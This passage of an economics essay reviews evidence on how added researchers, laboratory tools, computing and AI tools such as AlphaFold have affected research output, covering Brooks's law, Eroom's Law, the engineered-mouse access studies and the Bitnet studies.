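| Kortum | 1992, 1993 | 0.12 to 0.30 | – |
| Porter and Stern | 2000 | 0.20 to 0.85 | −0.19 to 0.98 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2004 | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Abdih and Joutz | 2006 | 0.21 | −0.44 |

Most values for λ lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and Besiroglu and colleagues use 0.4 in their illustrations. The values for β are far below the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, and the negative ones would mean that progress gets easier as knowledge accumulates. Porter and Stern measured output in patents, though, and a country can produce more and more patents without its productivity growing any faster.

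There are three reasons to think these estimates of λ are too low. Errors in measuring research effort pull a regression coefficient towards zero. Spending that goes into higher wages has the same effect. So does a short time window, because this year's budget may lead to patents several years from now.

Other errors push the estimates up. For example, companies tend to spend more when they already have promising ideas. Studies of individual firms also miss duplicated research. If two companies race to the same invention and one wins the patent, the winner's research looks productive, even though the industry paid twice for one result.

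### Brooks's law

Over weeks or months, adding people can even slow a project down. Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, states that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s.

He gave two main reasons. New programmers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. The work of coordinating also grows faster than the team. Ten people can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so if everyone needs to talk to everyone else, doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of conversations.

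The time spent training newcomers can produce the effect on its own. Suppose ten programmers have one month of work left, and five more join. For the first month the newcomers contribute nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team finishes only three-quarters of the work in that month and ends about five days late. With three months of work left, adding the newcomers would bring the finish forward by two weeks. With a month and a half left, it would not change the finish date.

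Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. The law applies to a single project with a deadline and closely connected parts. Newcomers to a field can work on separate problems, where they need much less help from the researchers already there.

### A defensible range for λ

For the first several years after a sudden increase in researchers, the evidence supports a λ between about 0.2 and 0.8, with 0.4 or 0.5 as a reasonable central value. The lower end is based on most of the regression estimates. The upper end allows for the biases that make those estimates too low, and it is close to both the highest figure in the table and the 0.75 that Bloom and colleagues used as a check. The natural experiments narrow this range very little, because none measured changes in both the number of working researchers and a field's rate of progress. With ten times as many researchers, a field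 would advance 1.6 times as fast at λ = 0.2, about 3 times as fast at 0.5 and 6.3 times as fast at 0.8.

The size of the effect depends partly on how long ago the newcomers arrived. In the first months, training them can make the effect negative. Over decades, the effect should be larger because newcomers open up new subfields and attract other researchers, as happened in chemistry. But by then the field has also moved on to harder problems, which again makes it difficult to separate λ from β.

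The effect of adding researchers also depends on whether everything else that research needs grows at the same time. Suppose researchers have an exponent of 0.5 and equipment has an exponent of 0.3. Doubling the researchers alone makes progress 1.4 times as fast, while doubling both makes it 1.7 times as fast. An economist who counted only people would estimate a λ of 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, for the same field. A shortage of posts or journal pages can also limit output, as it did for mathematicians.

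Finally, the productivity of the newcomers matters. The Soviet émigrés published four times as many papers as the average American mathematician, so headcount would greatly understate the research capacity they added. In a hiring boom, headcount usually overstates the added capacity. If a field doubles its staff with people who are half as productive as those already there, its effective effort rises by only 50 per cent, and an estimate based on headcount will give a λ of 0.41 when the true value is 0.7.

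## How much did new laboratory tools and materials raise research output?

Drug companies got much better tools between 1950 and 2010, yet each dollar they spent on research produced far fewer drugs. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, which adds up to a hundredfold fall over 60 years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip.

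### Cheaper steps, costlier drugs

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes enormous improvements in laboratory tools. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins the same chemical building blocks in many combinations, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening, in which robots test large collections of compounds against a protein, became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour needed to work out a protein's three-dimensional structure with X-rays fell by a factor of more than 1,000 over 50 years.

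According to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the FDA kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while spending per drug rose. The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar halved every nine years. That is a fall of 7.4 per cent a year, about twice the rate that Bloom and colleagues found for drugs. Part of the gap arises because Bloom and colleagues adjusted spending for wages instead of prices and started in 1970.

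In their 2012 paper, Scannell and colleagues offered four explanations. The first is that new drugs must compete with old ones whose patents have expired. The paper calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and the Beatles' records were nearly free. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. The second explanation is that regulators became more cautious, especially after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. The third is that companies made good profits for decades and got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. The fourth is that companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve the odds that a drug works in people.

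Only the last explanation is about tools. The other three would have reduced approvals per dollar even if the tools had worked perfectly, and the decline might have been steeper without the new tools. Failure rates in clinical trials are more direct evidence of whether the tools helped companies pick better drug candidates. If they had, more candidates should have passed, but Scannell and Bosley report that candidates are more likely to fail than in the 1970s. Tougher standards and harder diseases could also explain some of those failures.

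The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but Scannell notes that the average new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies now work more on rare diseases. He tells Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010. Estimates for large companies look worse. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that their average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. None of these figures measures health directly, and a count of approvals gives a Covid vaccine the same weight as a drug that barely improves on an old one.

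### Why a better test can matter more than a faster one

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to show how huge gains in speed could have had so little effect. They treat drug discovery as a series of decisions about which candidates to keep.

In the simplest version, a company has one laboratory test and many candidate drugs. Each candidate has a test score and a true quality, meaning how well it would do in patients, and both follow a bell curve. The correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A validity of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly by true quality, and 0 means its ranking is random.

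A candidate is good if its true quality exceeds a threshold that few candidates reach. The company cannot see true quality, so it picks the candidates with the highest test scores. Faster testing helps because it lets the company be more selective. If it tests 1,000 candidates for each one it needs, it can take only the top thousandth. The model then calculates what share of the chosen candidates are good.

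Suppose 1 per cent of all candidates are good. The model's equations then give these shares:

| Candidates tested for each one chosen | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.4 | Validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 28% | 46% |

If a company's test has a validity of 0.4 and the company tests 1,000 candidates for each one it chooses, 14 per cent of its choices will be good. Testing ten times as many candidates raises this share to 21 per cent. Improving the test's validity to 0.5 raises it to 23 per cent with no extra testing. If the company tests a hundred times as many candidates but its new test has a validity of only 0.3, the share is 15 per cent.

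Faster testing also helps more when the test is good. In the table, a hundredfold increase in testing adds 7 percentage points at a validity of 0.3 and 23 points at 0.5. But improving the test does not always help more than speeding up testing. If the company had started by testing only 100 candidates for each one it chose, about 9 per cent of its choices would have been good. Ten times as much testing would have raised this to 14 per cent, and the better test to only 13 per cent. Scannell and Bosley find that a gain of 0.1 in validity helps more than a tenfold increase in testing over much, but not all, of the range they examined.

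Adding weak tests is a poor substitute for one strong test. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test of validity 0.9, the company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three successive tests of validity 0.6, it screens 70, partly because each test wrongly rejects some good candidates.

The model explains Eroom's Law only if validity fell while the equipment improved. Scannell and Bosley suggest that it fell because companies first solved the diseases that had good tests. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Those drugs eventually became cheap generics, so companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests are poor guides. If this is right, the difficulty exponent β in medicine partly measures a shortage of good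 tests, and inventing better ones could reverse some of that difficulty.

Companies also replaced slow, informative tests with fast ones. Scannell told Lubroth that in the early 1970s, a team looking for drugs to reduce stomach acid tested a few compounds at a time in live animals. The team could measure a compound's strength, its passage through the body and its side effects at once. Later, companies often began by finding the compound that bound most strongly to a single protein, and discovered its faults too late to fix them.

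In the model, a small fall in validity can cancel a large gain in speed, but it is unknown whether this happened because nobody has measured how validity changed over the decades. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper that validity is hard to measure until projects succeed or fail. The recovery since 2010 offers some support for the idea that validity matters. Genetic methods have made laboratory tests more predictive for certain cancers and rare diseases, and Scannell thinks this explains the rise in approvals. He also told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

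Companies have weak incentives to invest in better tests, because patents protect that investment much less than they protect new molecules. Once a company publishes early results in patients, its competitors can pursue the same biological mechanism without paying for the test that identified it.

### Giving more scientists access to engineered mice

Tools, standards and spending changed together in drug discovery, so its history cannot show how much any one tool contributed. Natural experiments that changed access to a single tool give a better estimate of its effect.

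DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically altered mice that scientists use to study human disease. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in selected tissues, and Onco mice are prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016), academics had to buy costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. DuPont also claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, the NIH negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a simple, free licence for academic research.

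*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,041 other mice that the agreements did not affect. Most of the others were knock-out mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out technique but did not enforce it. For each mouse, the study counted later citations to the article that first described it, since scientists who use a mouse normally cite that article.

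From about two years after the agreements, annual citations to the affected mice were 30 per cent higher than the comparison group's record implied. The gain was 22 per cent in the first three years of that period and 43 per cent afterwards. Most of it came from people, places and subjects with no previous link to the mouse:

| Citations to the affected mice, by | Not previously linked to that mouse | Previously linked to that mouse |
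|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Subject keyword | +26% | Slight fall (not significant) |

The average mouse in the study had 11.7 new and 3.9 returning senior authors a year. At those averages, the percentages in the first row mean 4.4 more newcomers and 0.5 more returning authors, so newcomers account for about nine-tenths of the increase. A "newcomer" here is an author new to that particular mouse, who may have worked in mouse genetics for decades.

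The kind of research that grew depended on which obstacle the agreement removed. Before 1998, few laboratories could get Cre-lox mice. After the agreement, citations to them rose by 120 per cent in basic research journals, with no change in applied journals. Laboratories could already buy Onco mice but needed separate licences as they moved towards practical applications. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57 per cent in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones.

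Cheaper access could have discouraged scientists from creating new mice, because they could expect to earn less from them. In the version of their paper published in 2016, Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new mice.

These estimates measure how much scientists used the mice, not how much they discovered. Suppose every additional paper on a Cre-lox or Onco mouse came from a scientist who would otherwise have written about a knock-out mouse. The total number of papers would not have changed, but the estimate would still have been close to 30 per cent, because the comparison group was about sixteen times as large and its citations would hardly have fallen. The shift towards new subjects is therefore better evidence than the rise in citations that the agreements changed science, although a new keyword can mark either an important discovery or a minor variation.

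### Living libraries and satellite images

Biological resource centres store cell lines, microbes and other living materials, check that they are correctly labelled, and send samples to scientists who ask. Without these centres, a scientist who wants to build on a published experiment may have to ask its author for a sample, and the author may have lost or contaminated the material.

Scientists are more likely to deposit important materials, so articles about deposited materials would attract more citations even if the centres did nothing. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) therefore studied materials that reached a centre years after the original article appeared, because of outside events unrelated to the materials' quality. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how the deposit changed citations to those articles.

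Furman and Stern found that better materials did tend to end up in the centres, but that depositing a material itself also increased later research. An early draft of their paper put the increase in an article's citation rate at 81 per cent, with a larger effect for older knowledge. This is much bigger than the effect for the mice, possibly because a centre both provides access to materials and guarantees their quality. Stern told MIT News that access to earlier materials makes the next round of results more precise as well as cheaper. But the citation rate has the same weakness here, since scientists may have switched from one cell line to another.

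Data can work much like a physical tool. The US Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972, but for years their images were expensive and came with limits on sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied what happened as the price fell and the limits ended. They matched about 24,000 publications that used Landsat images to the almost 3,000 places they were about.

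Cheaper access increased both the number and the quality of these publications. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most. Those who began using the images after access improved tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics.

### Existing users, newcomers and new questions

A new tool can raise a field's output because its existing users get more done, because other people start using it, or because it makes new questions answerable. Forecasters who want to know how much a tool multiplies one person's work need evidence on the first effect, but the access studies provide the least evidence on it. Murray and colleagues found that scientists who had already published with an engineered mouse increased their use of it by 13 per cent, an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But these scientists had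 the mouse before the agreements, so they had already received most of its benefit. To measure that benefit, an economist would need to compare everything they published before and after they first got the mouse.

Gains from newcomers are also hard to translate into research productivity, because newcomers from outside science add to the field's research effort, while those from another part of science spend less time on their old subject. Landsat probably enabled some work that would not otherwise have existed, since a scientist who could not afford images of a region often had no other way to observe it. A mouse geneticist who could not get a Cre-lox mouse could usually work with other mice.

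New questions are even harder to value. They may open a line of research where progress is easy, which would lower β for a while. They may also attract attention mainly because they are new. Murray and colleagues followed citations until 2006, so they could see new subjects appear but could not tell whether those subjects led to treatments.

The evidence also has a selection problem, because economists seldom study tools that failed. Scientists campaigned throughout the 1990s for access to DuPont's mice, and the director of the NIH took part in the negotiations. Nobody makes that effort for a tool that does not work, and a useless tool receives few citations. Furman and Stern corrected for the fact that centres receive the better materials, but no such correction can account for tools that nobody wanted to store or share. Drug approval figures, by contrast, cover the whole industry, including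 every promising technique that disappointed, and the gains there are hard to see. If one new tool in five raises output by 30 per cent and the rest do nothing, the average effect is 6 per cent, but anyone who studies only the successes will find 30 per cent.

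## How much did computers, networks and design software raise research output?

The tools in the last section mostly gave scientists better things to study or faster ways to test them. Computers, networks and design software took over mental and clerical work such as calculating, passing on data and checking designs, so they are the closest precedents for AI. Their measured effects range from no detectable gain for the average life scientist who got email to a sixfold gain per decade for chip designers, though the largest figures are also the hardest to interpret.

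### Email between universities

Bitnet, a computer network that began in 1981, let academics exchange emails and data files. Universities joined it in different years, which created a natural experiment. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 US universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. They checked whether each pair of universities had written a paper together in each year, and compared pairs in which both had joined Bitnet with pairs in which at least one had not.

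Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, they became about 40 per cent more likely to publish together in a given year. The rise was from a very low base, since the average pair published together in only about one year out of 750. The likelihood did not change when only one of the two had joined. This suggests that email was responsible, because a university that was simply becoming more ambitious would have found new partners whether or not they were on the network. The increase was barely visible in the first year and became clear after two or three.

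Collaboration between top-tier and middle-tier universities rose by 133 per cent, while collaboration between top-tier universities showed no clear change. The effect was largest for top-tier and middle-tier pairs within 100 kilometres of each other, such as MIT and Northeastern. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email works best alongside in-person meetings, and that it let researchers divide the work. For example, a well-funded university could run the experiments and send the data to a neighbour for analysis.

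The seven journals published no more papers at the end of the period than at the start, so the data can show a change in who wrote the papers but not whether engineers discovered more.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) instead followed 3,771 individual US life scientists for up to 25 years and compared their output with and without Bitnet on campus. On average, scientists with access published about 3 per cent more papers, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Women published 13 per cent more and men 2 per cent more. Ding and colleagues think email helped women more because women were less free to move between jobs.

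They also report gains of 16 per cent for scientists 9 to 14 years past their PhD and 17 per cent for those at universities ranked 26th to 50th. The career-stage result is doubtful because its regression leaves out the ordinary differences in output between career stages, so the estimated effect of Bitnet includes them. Regressions that account for those differences show that scientists at that stage published about 13 per cent more than recent graduates anyway. The estimate for mid-ranked universities has the same flaw, but the ordinary difference there was small.

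The version published in 2010, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists and did find a positive average effect. The average gain was therefore small enough that whether it was detected depended on the choice of sample and method.

Patents are a clearer sign of extra output than journal articles, because their number is not limited by journal space. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after Bitnet arrived, mostly in newly formed teams, while corporate inventors without such connections did not.

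### A sensor that automated one research task

In November 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people control video games by moving their bodies. A week later, a Spanish student published software that connected it to ordinary computers. Until then, researchers who wanted machines to track movement used 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and wrote much of their own code to clean up the images. The Kinect did most of this cleanup automatically, and even a novice could use the results.

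Nobody had planned the Kinect as a research tool, so its arrival was unrelated to what researchers were already doing. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used papers from 2007 to 2014 to follow two groups of computer scientists and electrical engineers. The insiders had published on motion sensing before the Kinect, and the newcomers first did so afterwards. Furman and Teodoridis matched both groups with other researchers who had similar records. To measure the variety and direction of research, they used an algorithm that sorted papers into about 50 topics a year by the words in their abstracts.

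| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Newcomers | Newcomers, leaving out motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics covered per year | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| Shift towards new topics each year | +7% | +66% | +22% |

The effect appeared within a year of the launch and lasted. Counting citations as well as papers gave similar results, so researchers were not simply publishing weaker work. The insiders who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their research most. One insider adapted computer vision methods to diagnosing malaria. A newcomer who had worked on sound waves began using combined audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

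The 65 per cent figure for newcomers probably overstates the sensor's effect. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by their later papers on motion sensing. A researcher who wins a large grant or hires more students tends to write more papers on every subject, which makes a paper on motion sensing more likely too. Furman and Teodoridis interpret the 36 per cent rise in newcomers' other papers as a wider benefit of the technology, but these researchers' output may already have been rising for other reasons.

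The 9 per cent figure for insiders avoids this problem because researchers were classed as insiders based on their work before the launch. It amounts to about one extra paper per researcher every ten years. However, the main sample includes only people who published both before and after the launch, so it would miss any specialist who left research because of the Kinect.

### What ten times more computing power buys

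Computing power is a more general tool, and some fields have decades of records of how much they used. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected these records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the performance gain that goes with a tenfold increase in computing power.

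| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Share of variation that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points (a rating of playing strength) | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

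A straight line on this kind of graph means each equal gain takes ten times as much computing as the one before. Progress was steady because computing grew exponentially, by 38 per cent a year in chess and about 50 per cent in weather forecasting. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Judging by its average growth rate, the US weather agency's computing power rose about a hundred-million-fold in that time.

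For the games, this pattern arises partly because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 242 points gives the stronger player odds of about four to one, and a lead of 484 points gives odds of sixteen to one. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore multiplies the odds by four, which looks much less like diminishing returns. The forecasts are not measured on a logarithmic scale, and their returns plainly diminish.

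These estimates can also attribute gains from better algorithms to computing, because both improved over the same years. Suppose that ten times more computing adds 100 Elo points to a chess program, and that better algorithms add 20 points every year. Computing for chess grew tenfold about every seven years, so in that time ratings would rise by 100 points from computing and about 140 from algorithms. A line fitted to computing alone would show a gain of about 240 points per tenfold increase, with an almost perfect fit. That is very close to the actual estimate for chess, so we cannot rule out this explanation from the graph.

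Thompson and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing changes from one observation to the next instead of long-run levels. The gain per tenfold increase then fell from 242 to 93 points in chess and from 43 to 22 percentage points in drilling, but only from 246 to 209 points in Go. For weather, the effect remained significant only for three-day forecasts. They consider this test too strict because programmers may need time to make use of a faster machine.

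Thompson and colleagues base their main argument for a causal effect on experiments by engineers. The weather agency can run a forecast for two hours instead of one, see how much it improves, and use the result to justify buying computers. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, which is close to the higher estimate. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program would have reached the champion's level on a 1994 desktop computer, which suggests that better algorithms can replace an enormous amount of computing.

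Protein folding shows how much a program's design can matter. The 6.7-point estimate comes from only five programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, and these programs differed in design as well as in computing. Thompson and colleagues also report tests that gave more computing to a single program, Rosetta. The gain on the hardest proteins was well below 6.7 points, though they report it as 0.3 points per tenfold increase in their regression table and as 3 per cent in their text.

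The drilling result needs even more caution. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would by itself have raised its success rate by more than 200 points. The estimate is possible only because, in the same model, the success rate falls by 14 points every year as companies use up the easy sites. Thompson and colleagues had planned to include three other oil companies but found their data too sparse or unreliable.

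### Chip design software

Chip designers have relied on software for decades, because nobody can place millions of transistors by hand. The industry measures their productivity by the number of transistors designed per engineer-month. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* describes a cost model centred on this figure. According to Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, the chipmakers' consortium SEMATECH warned in 1997 that design productivity was growing by about 20 per cent a year while manufacturing capability grew by about 40 per cent.

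An improvement of 20 per cent a year amounts to sixfold in a decade, more than any single tool in this section achieved, but design teams still grew. A lecture on nanoHUB (2023) reproduces SEMATECH figures in which chip complexity rises by 58 per cent a year and productivity by 21 per cent, so teams would have to grow by 31 per cent a year. In the same figures, the staff for a leading chip rises from 210 in 1997 to 800 in 2002. These staff numbers follow the growth rates almost exactly, so the later ones are probably projections rather than counts of real teams.

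Foster says the industry never felt the effects of the gap. At SEMATECH's rates of 40 and 20 per cent, a leading chip in 2013 would have needed about 12 times as many engineers as one in 1997. Reuse may be part of the reason it did not. IEEE's *Design Productivity* lists reuse among the industry's responses, along with better tools and methods. An engineer who copies an existing processor onto a new chip adds millions of transistors with little new design work. This inflates the number of transistors per engineer, but it also means that a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as hard to design.

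Software also made complicated chips easier to design, which gave engineers more to check. By 2001, designing a chip routinely cost tens of millions of dollars, while the masks and test equipment needed to start manufacturing it cost about one million, according to ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001), an industry roadmap. Much of the design effort now goes into verification, which is checking that a design works before a factory makes it. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* puts verification at up to 70 per cent of project effort and calls verification engineers the fastest-growing job category in chip development.

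### "No Silver Bullet"

Fred Brooks, known for his law about adding staff to late software projects, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

Brooks divided programming into essential and accidental work. The essential work is deciding what a program must do and how its parts fit together. The accidental work is expressing that design in a programming language and making it run within a computer's limits on speed and memory. He argued that most of the big gains so far had come from removing accidental obstacles. But eliminating all accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up at least nine-tenths of their time.

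*The mythical silver bullet*, a blog post, recounts that Brooks reviewed his prediction in 1995 and concluded that it had held, though he was assessing his own work. Chip design offers some outside evidence. All its new tools and methods together raised output per engineer about sixfold in a decade, even on a measure that counts copied transistors. The Kinect suddenly removed a large piece of accidental work, and specialists' output rose by 9 per cent. Both results fit Brooks's argument, although neither comes from ordinary software development.

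Brooks's prediction was also limited to ruling out a tenfold gain from a single development within ten years. A series of tools that together add 20 per cent a year would compound to a tenfold gain in under 13 years. He also assumed that tools would leave the essential work to people, which may not hold for AI coding assistants that make design decisions.

### Size, delay and who gained

A single new tool raised established researchers' output by a small amount. The best estimates are 9 per cent for motion-sensing specialists and roughly 3 per cent for life scientists with email. The much larger figures measure other things, such as new partnerships between universities, the output of people who chose to take up a tool, or many years of successive improvements. The small figures are therefore a better starting point for forecasting how much one tool speeds up an established researcher. However,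 publication counts may understate the benefit if researchers used the time they saved to attempt harder problems.

The delay before a tool had an effect depended on how much people had to reorganise. The Kinect was cheap and ready to use, and it affected publications within a year. Email over Bitnet was just as easy to use, but it had almost no detectable effect on collaboration after one year. The effect took two or three years because researchers first had to find partners and finish joint projects.

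Cheap tools mainly helped researchers outside the leading group, including those at middle-ranked universities, women and newcomers to a subject, much as free access to engineered mice did. Large-scale computing, by contrast, went to whoever could afford it. Thompson and colleagues note that BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total each owned a supercomputer more powerful than the one the US weather agency used for national forecasts.

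## What have AI tools done for scientists and software developers so far?

AI tools have changed how scientists and programmers work, but studies from outside the frontier AI companies differ on how much the tools help. Estimates range from a 19 per cent slowdown among experienced programmers in early 2025 to a self-reported threefold speed-up among technical workers a year later. Most of the spread comes from differences in comparison groups and from whether the studies measured output or relied on people's own estimates.

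### AlphaFold and the biologists who solve protein structures

Economists have studied AlphaFold 2 more closely than any other scientific AI tool. This Google DeepMind system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Determining one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted shapes for free in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later. The system's accuracy surprised specialists, so its release resembles a natural experiment.

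Predictions do not seem to have replaced experiments in biology. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) counted the structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. The rate hardly changed after July 2021, and leading journals kept publishing the results as often as before.

AlphaFold changed how biologists worked. Most protein structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers work out a protein's shape from the way it scatters X-rays. This is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, crystallographers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close relative in the archive than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was under 10 points, and AlphaFold had supplied more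 than half of the starting shapes that researchers reported for proteins with no close relative. A hard step had become easier, but the field did not solve noticeably more structures, probably in part because researchers still had to grow the crystals and collect the X-ray data.

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared structural biologists who adopted AlphaFold with others who had similar earlier careers. It counted researchers as adopters if their papers built on AlphaFold, directly or through a chain of citations. Adopters deposited 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 per cent more papers, so the apparent benefit is almost twenty times larger when measured in structures than in papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, kept control of the methods and analysis.

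A rise of almost half among adopters is hard to reconcile with a flat total for the field unless many adopters would have deposited more anyway. Hill and Stein cite work by Zhengyi Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold. Matching researchers on their past careers removes some of this difference, but it can't account for a researcher who has just won a large grant. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AlphaFold made researchers more productive or productive researchers chose AlphaFold. The archive's total is the safer guide because it does not depend on who adopted the tool, but nobody knows how many structures biologists would have solved without AlphaFold.

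*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins instead of people, which avoids the problem that researchers choose whether to adopt a tool. AlphaFold predicts some proteins with high confidence throughout and others only in part. After its release, deposits of structures for fully predicted proteins rose by 41 per cent relative to proteins with no usable prediction. The growth came from proteins that already had a structure, for which deposits rose by 64 per cent. Deposits of first structures did not increase. Biologists deposited more structures of known proteins in new shapes, or bound to drugs and other molecules, and fewer structures with entirely new folds.

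The 41 per cent rise and the flat total could both be right if biologists moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. But Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins biologists chose had fallen by about one point, a small change given a standard deviation of more than ten. They also cite Jerry Qian, who found a shift away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes. Economists using much the same archive therefore do not yet agree on whether AlphaFold shifted experiments toward or away from well-predicted proteins.

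### Biologists who use protein structures

AlphaFold may have mattered more to biologists who study what proteins do. Hill and Stein examined about 547,000 well-documented proteins, of which around 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for these solved proteins but a great deal for the rest, so Hill and Stein used the solved ones as the comparison group. They left out papers that merely reported a structure. Research on the unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the solved ones, and the gap had reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024.

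In the early stages of drug research, Hill and Stein found no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures. They measured this by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone isn't enough to start a drug project, because researchers must first establish what the protein does and whether it plays a part in disease.

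As with the engineered mice, the rise in basic research is relative, and some of it may reflect biologists moving from solved proteins to unsolved ones. If AlphaFold caused the whole 35 per cent rise, it accounts for about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins, but only about 2 per cent of all protein papers that year cited it. Hill and Stein think many users neglect to cite it. They also found that papers on unsolved proteins were about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on solved ones, which suggests that it contributed to the rise but does not show how much.

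### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Most of the AI they used was older machine learning for analysing data, such as image-recognition networks, and chatbots accounted for a small share.

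The threefold difference in output could arise even if AI had no effect, because prolific scientists have more chances to use it. Hao and colleagues found AI in 0.75 per cent of papers. Suppose nine scientists in ten write 4 papers each, the tenth writes 40, and every paper has the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper would then average about 22 papers, and everyone else about 7.

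Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, and among those who published continuously for several years. These checks make other explanations less likely but don't rule them out. For example, a scientist whose laboratory expanded later in their career would still write more papers and have more opportunities to use AI. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

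They also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. They used another language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In random batches of papers, the distance from the centre of the batch to the farthest paper was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less than papers that built on the same conventional one. Hao and colleagues think scientists crowd into subjects with plentiful data, and that some duplicate one another's work without noticing. If so, AI could lower λ, the exponent that measures how well a field uses additional researchers.

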